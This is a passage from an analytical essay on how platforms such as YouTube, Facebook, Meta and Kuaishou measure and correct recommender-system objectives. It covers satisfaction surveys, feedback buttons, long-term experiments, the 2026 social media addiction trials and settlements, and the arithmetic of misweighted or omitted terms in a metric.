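The null results are still evidence. If engagement ranking makes the typical user much more hostile through the posts it shows them, removing it for three months should produce a noticeable change, but Guess and colleagues didn't find one. The experiment on like-minded sources is especially hard to explain away because it greatly changed what people saw and its estimates were precise.

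The effects researchers have found are also small compared with the political polarization critics usually want to explain. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap in Americans' warmth toward the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or roughly 24 degrees in total. The five alternative rankings reduced the gap by 1.5 degrees. Facebook also didn't exist for about the first half of those four decades.

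Defenders of the stronger claim can reply that most of the harm comes through creators and friends, which these experiments can't measure. That might be true, and complaints from publishers and political parties on Facebook are some evidence for it. But these indirect effects would have to be many times larger than the direct ones, and that needs separate evidence. Otherwise no experiment on individual users could count against the claim. A better test would change the ranking for whole countries or regions and compare them with others, which a platform could do much more easily than an outside researcher.

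## Can users correct the objective through surveys and buttons?

Milli and colleagues produced a less hostile Twitter feed by asking readers whether they wanted to see each tweet. A platform can't ask about everything, because people would soon stop answering or stop using the app. It asks a few users about a few items and uses their answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Many platforms also provide buttons, such as "not interested", so that users can complain without waiting to be asked.

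Surveys and buttons are the closest thing platforms have to the feedback in Silver and Sutton's design, where a user's reported satisfaction adjusts the reward. But a model predicts most of the feedback that goes into a platform's formula.

### From a survey answer to a reward

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, describe how Google makes these guesses on a large platform that they don't name. The platform shows surveys to users at random and asks them to rate an item from their recent history. A neural network learns to predict the rating from what the system knows about the user, the item and the context. It can then estimate a rating for everything that anyone watches, and the platform can add these estimates to a ranking score. Google's recommender uses reinforcement learning, so the estimates go into its reward:

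reward = f(engagement, predicted satisfaction)

Christakopoulou and colleagues list both adding and multiplying as options for f, and the choice can change which video earns the higher reward. Suppose someone watches five minutes of one video, with a predicted satisfaction of 0.9, and ten minutes of another, with a predicted satisfaction of 0.3. If the reward is minutes multiplied by satisfaction, the first video earns 4.5 and the second earns 3. If the reward is minutes plus twice the satisfaction score, the first earns 6.8 and the second earns 10.6. Both formulas include satisfaction, but the second gives it too little weight to offset the five extra minutes of watching.

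Google had good reason to ask people instead of relying on their behaviour. Christakopoulou and colleagues compared more than two million survey answers with how much of each item the person had finished. On average, people gave higher ratings when they had finished more of an item, but those who had finished the same proportion often gave very different ratings. Other signals are ambiguous too. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with interaction grounded learning* (2023) compares them to a wagging tail, which means excitement in a dog and outrage in a cat. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who shares every video, including ones they rate one or two stars, so the system learns to give that viewer's shares little weight.

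In live tests, Google's new reward led to significantly more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although the reward didn't include them. This is somewhat reassuring, because a recommender trained on predicted satisfaction could have learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes instead of satisfying users.

The approach has spread beyond feeds. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses interaction logs and explicit ratings to predict how satisfied people are with AI overviews, the AI-written summaries on search pages. Chatbot companies get similar data from the thumbs-up button.

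### Valued watch time

The best-known measure that uses survey answers is YouTube's valued watch time, the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars. YouTube also asks viewers why they chose a rating, such as whether the video was inspirational or meaningful.

Valued watch time counts minutes only if the viewer rates the video well enough, so it leaves out time that viewers think they wasted. But it still favours creators who can stretch out a decent video. Suppose a viewer gives the one-minute lesson in Goodrow's bow-tie example five stars, then watches seven minutes of the ten-minute comedy version and gives that four stars. The lesson gets one minute of valued watch time and the comedy gets seven.

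The measure also depends on people being willing to give low ratings. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get answers other than four or five on five-point scales. If 95% of viewing time received four or five stars, valued watch time would be almost the same as watch time. YouTube tried to get around this in one survey by offering a single negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

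### Predicting the missing answers

According to Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though they do better in certain cases. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so these predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2² = 0.04). The other 96% comes from factors the models miss, probably including the viewer's mood and some careless tapping.

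Suppose predictions and answers both follow bell curves. When the model predicts that a viewer will like a video more than average, it will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Such a weak signal can still be useful because a platform chooses from thousands of candidates, and a signal helps more when there is a lot to choose from. The top 1% of videos by predicted satisfaction would be about half a standard deviation better than average in actual satisfaction, which is a worthwhile improvement. But their predicted scores would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, so anyone who judged the feed by those scores would greatly overestimate how much people liked it. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The calculation also assumes that the relationship holds for the most extreme predictions, where Manheim and Garrabrant would expect it to fail.

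Several platforms said that the same model worked better for some users than for others, and that its performance also varied by type of content, for example between cats and politics. A model that is acceptable on average can therefore predict poorly on the topics where a platform most needs correcting. The remedy is to collect more survey answers on those topics, but they are scarce.

### Who gets a question, and who answers it

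In Google's case, users answered about 2% of surveys, and only one in thousands of engagement signals came with a rating. Answers are even rarer at Kuaishou. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users respond to fewer than 2% of them. At those rates, at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer, so someone who watches a hundred videos a day would answer at most about once every hundred days. With enough users, the company can still learn a lot about people in general, but hardly anyone gives it enough answers to correct their own feed.

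The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 viewers see a survey and half are satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied viewers respond but only 1% of the others do, the platform gets 15 good ratings and 5 bad ones, so 75% of viewers appear satisfied. Google researchers studied this problem in a 2020 paper, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, which Li and colleagues cite.

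A common remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the chance that such a person would respond. In the example, each good rating counts 1/0.03 ≈ 33 times and each bad one counts 1/0.01 = 100 times. Each group then adds up to the correct total of 500.

A platform knows how response rates vary with age, country and time spent on the app, but not how they vary with satisfaction, because it doesn't know how satisfied the viewers who didn't respond were. Weighting responses by these known factors can correct the results if, say, young people are harder to please and also less likely to respond. But if annoyed people of every age close the survey without answering, the bias remains.

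Kuaishou further limits who sees its questionnaire by showing it only after someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, because Li and colleagues wanted answers from people who had actually seen the video. This is sensible, but it excludes everyone who swiped away at once, and they are probably the least satisfied viewers. The system still records that they left, but not whether they were bored, disgusted or in a hurry.

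### A week of Kuaishou's questionnaire

Kuaishou's system is called EASQ. The app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the video, and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The app collects thousands of clicks and watch times for every answer, so the answers would have little effect in ordinary training.

Li and colleagues therefore give the questionnaires a small set of parameters of their own. The main ranking model can use what these parameters have learned, but training on clicks and watch time can't overwrite them. The whole system minimizes a sum of three losses, where a loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is:

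total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × questionnaire loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The behaviour loss penalizes the main model for ranking videos differently from how users' actions suggest. The questionnaire loss does the same for the separate part, using the survey answers. The alignment loss pushes the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they didn't. EASQ updates continuously as answers come in, so new feedback can change the rankings without anyone having to decide on new weights. EASQ is among the publicly documented systems closest to the automatic outer loop that Silver and Sutton describe.

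Kuaishou compared EASQ with its existing system for seven days in two parts of its service, using 5.1% of its main traffic:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

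These results are good for a company that is pleased with a gain of 0.1%, but modest for users. If 70% of answers had been "satisfied" before, a relative rise of 0.93% would bring the share to about 70.7%.

Watch time and satisfaction rose together, so the test doesn't show what Kuaishou would do if they conflicted. Li and colleagues take the extra time in the app as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week of heavier use is weak evidence of that. They also defend the questionnaire by showing that people who tap "satisfied" engage more with the video than they usually do. That is somewhat reassuring, but the reason to run a survey is that behaviour can mislead, so agreement with behaviour can't be the main test of whether the survey works.

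Li and colleagues also varied λ₂, the weight on the alignment loss. The rankings improved as the weight rose, then got worse beyond a certain point. The researchers scored the rankings against the questionnaires themselves, so too much emphasis on survey answers made the system worse at predicting survey answers. The decline is therefore not evidence that pleasing users eventually conflicts with engaging them. The researchers' explanation is that the extra weight weakened what the model learned from behaviour. This is plausible, because with so few survey answers a model needs clicks and watch time to learn what people like. If so, a platform can't simply replace engagement with satisfaction.

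### The company picks the question

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would anger others. They saw similar differences between asking whether people like a post and asking whether it is "good for the world". Someone can enjoy a cruel joke and still think the world would be better without it, and it isn't obvious which opinion a feed should follow.

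A well-chosen survey question can improve what a recommender shows people. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it expected people to call them "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12%, without anyone having to decide which posts were false.

But companies can also search for a question that gives the answer they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment until it finds an innocuous wording that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Using the question may well have improved the feed. If they are right, though, staff had already decided which posts were bad, and the survey made their decision look as if it came from users.

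A company can also choose questions by how well they serve its own goal. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Meta survey that asks people how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They put two other questions to separate groups, asking whether a video was worth the person's time and how well it matched their interests. Unlike Kuaishou, Meta also surveyed people who had skipped the video.

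Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict who would come back the next day:

| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "likely to return" | 83.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% |

Asking people whether they will return is a good way to predict whether they will, but asking whether the video was worth their time didn't help at all. A company that selects survey questions by how well they predict retention would therefore drop the one that comes closest to asking whether people were glad they watched. Someone who wants to quit the app and can't could truthfully answer "very likely" when asked whether they will return, which is the question Meta prefers. That answer would improve the company's forecast of its own metric without providing the check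 on the metric that the user needed.

Meta used the answers cautiously. A simple model predicts the chance that a user would say they are likely to return. Videos with a predicted chance above 0.76 get a fixed boost, those below 0.38 get a penalty that grows as the chance falls, and the rest keep their scores. Meta set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the predictions below it would be right, so roughly two in five penalties are mistakes.

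In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or three extra sessions for every 10,000. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and uses of "not interested" by 2.6%. So users probably got a slightly better feed, even though the question was about coming back. The first version of the paper presented the survey as a way to capture long-term satisfaction, but the 2026 version says that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish any longer-term value for users.

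### Do YouTube's buttons work?

A button at least lets users choose when to complain and what about. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) argues that controls and settings, where they exist, often provide the most accurate data on what people value in the long run, because people use them to state their preferences directly. These controls help users only if the platform acts on those preferences.

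Two studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions about this. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment by the nonprofit Mozilla with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Each volunteer's randomly assigned group determined whether pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history, or nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to a video the volunteer had rejected.

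Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used sock puppets (automated accounts that pretend to be people) to test ways of removing a topic from the YouTube homepage. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the political left or the alt-right, after which the topic filled between a fifth and two fifths of its homepage. It then spent 40 rounds trying to remove the topic with a single method, and the researchers compared its homepage before and after.

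| Control | Mozilla: similar recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: average fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |

Mozilla concluded that the controls don't work, while Liu and colleagues called "not interested" a clear winner. Both can be right because they tested different things.

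The most obvious difference is persistence. A sock puppet pressed "not interested" every time its topic appeared on the homepage, for up to 40 rounds. In Mozilla's study, 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos on any topic, or about five each over several months. Mozilla acknowledges that it's unclear whether a single press should suppress a whole topic. Someone who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may be tired of hearing about the war or may dislike that presenter.

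The sock puppets also had a short history on one subject, and they stopped watching videos about it once they started pressing buttons. A real person may have years of history and may keep clicking on the videos they complain about. YouTube then gets one signal that the person dislikes the topic and many that they like it. The sock-puppet result is probably close to the best a determined user could achieve, and Mozilla's is closer to what an ordinary user gets.

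The studies also looked at different parts of the site. Liu and colleagues' 88% applies only to the homepage. They found no significant effect from any button on recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla's figures combine the two places, but *Meager and inadequate*, also from Mozilla, reports that the controls worked less well beside a video. This is consistent with YouTube's explanation on its help page that the current video is the main signal for what to suggest next to it. A user who wants to escape a topic therefore has to stop watching videos about it, even if they use the buttons.

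The studies' disagreement about which button is best is harder to explain. In the sock-puppet study, "Don't recommend channel" removed almost everything from the rejected channels but left other channels on the same topic. Mozilla measured similarity to a particular video, so removing one channel would naturally have a larger effect on its results. But the button still performed best when Mozilla compared only videos from different channels, so the difference in measurement can't be the whole explanation. Chance may have played a part, since Liu and colleagues had only five accounts for each combination of topic and method.

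### Who uses the controls?

Users can't benefit from an effective button if they don't know it exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44% had never noticed the "not interested" button. Among those who knew about it and had seen unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. About 94% knew about the dislike button, which is much less effective on the homepage.

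Users give more feedback when the controls are better designed. When Mozilla put its one-click button on every video, people gave 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 without it. A few extremely active users made that comparison unreliable, but the rate among everyone else also rose, from 23 to 50. Most of the platforms at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of users ever use controls other than "follow", but one had raised participation as much as tenfold through measures such as making the controls easier to find.

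Defaults have an even larger effect. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, compared two default settings for a feature that hides the number of likes on posts. When the feature was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, whereas 35% left it on when that was the default.

Neither number is a good estimate of how many people want to hide likes. The first seems to reflect indifference to settings, but in the second case 65% of people changed one, perhaps because they cared a lot about seeing likes or because the app made it easy to switch them back on. Low use of a control doesn't show that users are content, since a company that wants to claim they prefer the current design can usually produce low use by making the alternative opt-in.

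As Liu and colleagues point out, users can press "not interested" only after YouTube has recommended the video, and better design won't remove that limit. The delay hardly matters if the video is boring, but a frightening or misleading one may already have done harm.

### Learning from the few who complain

A platform can get much more out of rare complaints by using them to predict what other people would complain about. Facebook has a small "X" in the corner of each post that lets users hide it. In 2022 the company found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, according to Cunningham and colleagues. It still trained a model to predict which posts a user would hide and added the predictions to the ranking.

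Compared with a control group, users rated posts 3.3% higher for being worth their time, 3.9% higher for helping them understand political issues, and 4.3% higher for leading to useful political discussions. "Viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. These effects are large for ranking changes and several times larger than EASQ's, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the two companies asked different questions.

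People who never pressed the "X" could benefit too, because the model applied to everyone. Facebook, by contrast, had counted "angry" reactions as a reason to show people more posts. The "X" was a rarer signal than the "angry" reaction, but its meaning was clearer, and it seems to have done more good.

But once complaints affect other people's feeds, some users will complain in order to change what others see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter which found that users reported and dismissed posts to help their own accounts or a cause they supported. A political group can organize its members to report an opponent, and a model that treats those reports as sincere will hide the opponent from people who would have been interested. This is another case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, except that users are now gaming the correction instead of the original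 metric.

Surveys are harder to manipulate in this way because the platform decides at random whom to ask. An organized group can't volunteer its answers, and if questionnaires appear for one view in 200, most of its members won't get the chance to rate the posts they care about. However, random sampling doesn't correct for people who decline to answer.

Platforms have tried to protect their buttons by limiting how much any signal can count and by giving users trust scores. A report from someone with a high score may push a post down at once, while other reports only send it to a human reviewer. Facebook also tried to find accounts that attracted negative reactions from many different kinds of people. This identified low-quality content well enough to raise users' quality ratings by more than 2%. It should also be harder to exploit, because a group that wants to bury an opponent would need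 help from people who don't share its views.

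## What decided whether a company changed a flawed metric?

Surveys and complaints can expose a flaw in a ranking formula, but someone at the company then has to approve the fix. At Facebook, approval depended heavily on whether the fix made people open the app less often.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the results alarmed some employees. Users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. According to an internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, this was especially true of the top one or two percent of posts by reach.

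The pattern doesn't prove that the ranking formula favoured bad posts. A baby photo mostly reaches the parents' friends, while a post that reaches millions will be seen by plenty of people who don't care for it. But the pattern was a good reason to try a correction, so the staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and the feed ranked those posts lower.

In early tests, people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this number, which the company calls "sessions". An internal summary described the results as good except for the drop in sessions, and gave that drop as the reason for trying something else.

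Facebook approved the team's second version, which demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, and it didn't reduce sessions or time spent.

The decision amounts to a simple rule:

show as few "bad for the world" posts as possible, provided that sessions do not fall

Under this rule, users' answers can change the feed only if the change does not hurt the company. Silver and Sutton's design would put those answers first, but Facebook put a company-wide goal ahead of them.

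Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the Times that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions. There is also a fair argument for caution, because the survey asked about the world, and people may want to see some posts they think the world would be better without. If they open the app less, they may like the new feed less. Facebook could have tested this by keeping a small group on the stronger version for a year, but Roose and colleagues describe no such test.

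The company could change its ranking quickly when it wanted to. A few days after the November 2020 election, with false claims of fraud spreading, Zuckerberg agreed to put more weight on Facebook's quality score for news publishers. CNN and NPR quickly became more visible, and hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent."

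Staff had also built a model to demote "hate bait", meaning posts that don't break the rules themselves but provoke many hateful comments. Two people told the Times that Facebook used it only in groups because the policy team thought that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this and said the reason was that opponents could bury a page by filling it with toxic comments. Any penalty based on other people's behaviour has this problem, so the limit may have been sensible even if politics also played a part.

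### What a short test misses

Launch tests usually last one or two weeks, which can be too short to show a change's long-term effect. When Facebook stopped using some quality terms to rank certain users' feeds, those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show ads) made the most difference.

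A likely explanation is that people learn to distrust headlines that promise too much. They click at first, but after being disappointed many times, they may stop clicking or open the app less. Two weeks of data would include the extra clicks but miss most of this learning.

Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem, because broad satisfaction measures barely change in an ordinary test. A Facebook document from 2020 called them "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". After a two-week test, a team has a precise figure for sessions and an imprecise one for satisfaction, so even a manager who cared equally about both would mostly act on sessions.

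### Google's study of ads

Google's search advertising team had the same problem. Adding an ad to the results page can bring more clicks immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which the team called "ads blindness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the team measured this learning.

Suppose Google wants to know what happens if it shows fewer ads. It gives one group of users a version of the page with fewer ads every day for about three months. Each day, it also picks a new random group from users who otherwise see the usual number of ads, and gives them the reduced version for that day only. Both groups see the same version on any given day, so if the first group clicks on ads more readily, the reason must be what its members saw on earlier days.

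The researchers found that people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly along an exponential curve:

change after t months = g × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here g is the eventual change and τ sets how slowly people learn. In an invented example, the usual page earns $100 and the page with fewer ads earns $85 at first. People eventually become 20% more willing to click, and τ is a month and a half.

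| Time since the change | Increase in willingness to click | Revenue, compared with $100 |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | $85 |
| Two weeks | about 6% | about $90 |
| Three months | about 17% | just under $100 |
| One year | 20% | $102 |

The page with fewer ads overtakes the usual one only after three months. A two-week test would show a 10% loss, and most companies would probably drop the idea.

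Google acted on results of this kind. Over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. In 2011 it had also changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. Their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) concludes that the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked determines how willing they are to click on more.

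The team couldn't run a three-month study for every change, so it built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measurements available in a short test. But the model is another proxy, and each study supplied only one data point for building it, which left the team with what it called "extremely small data at Google". The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Experiments on users also can't show how advertisers or video creators will respond.

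### Sending fewer notifications

Facebook later got a similar result with notifications. In *Analytics at Meta* (2023), five of the company's data scientists describe a test in which they sent people only a few notifications, chosen partly by how highly the recipients were likely to rate them in a survey. Use of the app fell at first. The team suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use Facebook more, so it kept the experiment going for a year. Use slowly recovered and ended up higher than in the comparison group.

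The hunch mattered a great deal here because the early data suggested the change was failing, and someone had to believe in it enough to continue the experiment anyway.

A metric can also hide the fact that many notifications are useless. Meta (2022) describes a system that sent Instagram's daily digest to the people most likely to click on it. The click rate rose, but many of the digests went to active users who would have seen the same posts anyway. Suppose one person opens Instagram on 95% of days without a notification and 96% with one, while another goes from 20% to 30%. A hundred notifications would produce one extra visit from the first person and ten from the second, but a team that counts clicks will notify the first if that person clicks more often.

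These cases are encouraging, but companies have a reason to publish those in which treating users better also helped the business. Some corrections presumably reduce use permanently. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but that others were not. A longer test can justify a correction to executives only if the correction eventually helps the company; otherwise it gives them a more reliable estimate of the loss.

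### Who has to accept the loss

A company can protect a correction by keeping the people who judge it from worrying about lost revenue. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Team Launched Changes That Negatively Impacted Revenue Substantially* quotes a Google engineer who called it "completely false" that the company reverses any search change that hurts earnings. The engineer recalled helping to launch ranking changes that cut revenue substantially, then hearing about the loss months later "through the grapevine". The engineer said revenue is not part of the search team's incentives.

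This account comes from one employee defending an employer and is hard to check, but the arrangement it describes would explain a lot. A Facebook team that wanted to demote bad posts saw in its test how doing so affected sessions, and several employees told the Times they often had to show that a fix wouldn't hurt growth.

Google has also been tempted by a flawed metric, the number of searches. Near Media's *Is Google's engagement-hacking masking stalled growth?* quotes a 2019 email in which Ben Gomes, then head of search, pointed out that the company could easily increase this number in ways that would be bad for users. For example, it could turn off spelling correction, so that somebody who misspelled "restaurant" and got useless results would search again and raise the count. YouTube's old click metric had the same flaw, but Gomes recognized the problem with counting searches before anyone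 had to discover it in the data.

Near Media also reports that Google deliberately made its search results worse in a 2020 experiment and that revenue didn't change. If so, commercial pressure alone would not have protected the quality of the results, at least during the experiment. A company with no serious rival could let its results get worse for some time without losing revenue.

YouTube's leaders accepted a 20% fall in views in 2012, but they had already decided that views were the wrong metric. Companies find it much harder to accept a fall in a metric they still use to judge themselves.

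### The 2026 trials

Cunningham and colleagues list other sources of pressure on platforms to care about quality, including advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. In 2026, American courts became one of the most expensive sources of that pressure.

In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) and also denied the companies a new trial (Business and Human Rights Centre). By mid-July, both companies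 were appealing (1290 WJNO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

The Los Angeles verdict came a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *"Earthquake for Big Tech"*, 2026). New Mexico had accused Meta of endangering children and breaking consumer protection law. The state's judgments against Meta exceed $900 million, and the company is challenging them (Fortune, 2026).

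Two later trials ended in settlements. In the first, which began in federal court on August 18, states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta agreed eight days later to settle the claims of 47 states. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. The judge approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

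The other was a second Los Angeles case, against Meta and Snapchat's owner, Snap. The two plaintiffs complained about features such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. Meta settled during jury selection, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported the following Monday that Snap had settled too.

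Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teen mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reported that Meta called its safety practices best-in-class at the federal trial. Some research supports the first argument, since experiments on ranking have found little effect on the average adult's well-being. But the Los Angeles jury only had to decide whether the companies had been careless and whether that had contributed to one young woman's harm.

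For the same reason, the verdict is weak evidence about any particular metric. YouTube's billion-hour goal came up at the trial, but the case was about addictive design, which also includes features unrelated to ranking weights. Finding a service addictive doesn't require a jury to estimate what would have happened if the company had ranked videos by survey answers.

Regulators in the European Union can act without waiting for an injured user to sue. In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos and liking posts. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and made a binding commitment that August to withdraw it from the EU. TikTok had little to lose, because the scheme was new and had launched in only two EU countries. The Commission's case against TikTok's main app concerns much more valuable features. In February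 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalized recommender system, breaks EU law.

### What Meta agreed to change

The settlement with the states mostly limits when and how long teenagers can use Meta's apps. It doesn't tell the company what to optimize, so Meta can keep the same ranking formula. Fortune reports that under-18s in participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day in total across all their Facebook and Instagram accounts. Only a parent can lift it. A second default blocks the apps between midnight and 6 a.m.

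Unlike a better metric, a cap of this kind works even if nobody knows exactly what is wrong with the formula. It also doesn't depend on teenagers finding a setting. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to internal Meta documents from 2022 quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, young users rarely change their settings, and some found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings. But a cap applies in the same way whether the time was well spent or not.

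Other terms relate more closely to the recommender. Stocktonia reports that Meta will offer under-18s feeds that are not personalized and will send fewer push notifications. Sending fewer notifications is a slightly odd concession, because Meta's own data scientists had found years earlier that it led people to use Facebook more.

Critics think the deal was too lenient on Meta. Rubinowitz told Techopedia that it was a "major win for Meta" and that the states had gone to trial demanding that the company remove infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithms trained on children's data. Fortune considers the curbs on infinite scroll and autoplay the core of the agreement. The disagreement is partly about whether restricting a feature for teenagers is enough when the states had wanted it removed. Meta's shares rose in early trading, which suggests that investors had feared harsher terms.

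The two-hour limit will fall to one hour if other social media platforms agree to similar terms, according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Agrees To Pay Nearly $17B in Settlement with States*. Fortune sees this as a way to put pressure on TikTok and YouTube, and it may well be. It also addresses an obstacle to correcting a metric. If Meta alone sends teenagers away after an hour, many of them will probably open TikTok, so Meta would lose usage with very little benefit to the teenagers.

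## When does revising a metric repair it?

Some of the platforms' revisions clearly helped users and others did little, and some simple arithmetic accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a system has 10 units of effort to split between two things, a and b. On a video site, a might be how well the videos hold attention and b how useful they are. The value to users is

value = √a + √b

Because of the square roots, the first few units of either quantity add more value than later ones. The best split is five units each, for a value of 4.47. If the metric counts only √a, the system puts all ten units into a, and the value is 3.16.

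Now suppose the engineers notice the problem and add a term for b, but give it only half the weight it deserves. The metric becomes √a + 0.5√b, the system chooses a = 8 and b = 2, and the value rises to 4.24. This crude fix recovers about 82% of the loss, and even smaller weights help:

| Weight on √b | a | b | Value | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0% |
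| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.83 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 82% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 100% |

This is good news for Silver and Sutton, because it suggests that user feedback only has to get the weights roughly right.

But suppose a third thing, c, matters as much as the other two, perhaps whether the videos are true. The value is now √a + √b + √c, and the best split gives 5.48. A metric that weighs a and b perfectly but omits c drives c to zero, for a value of 4.47. Changing the weights on a and b won't raise c. The metric needs a term for c, and even half the proper weight would raise the value to 5.27.

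*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls the error with b "misweighting". It distinguishes this from using the wrong quantity to represent a concept, as YouTube did when it used clicks to measure interest, and from measuring the right thing in only part of the relevant domain. Facebook's 2021 correction had this last problem because it covered only political posts.

The example also shows how a company can improve its metric repeatedly and still leave users worse off than before it started optimizing. If effort was evenly spread at first, the value was 5.48. Optimizing a alone cuts it to 3.16, adding b at half weight raises it to 4.24, and weighting b correctly raises it to 4.47. Each revision beats the previous formula in an A/B test.

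### What happens to the things a metric omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the general version of this result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs between them. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as high as possible.

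If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged.

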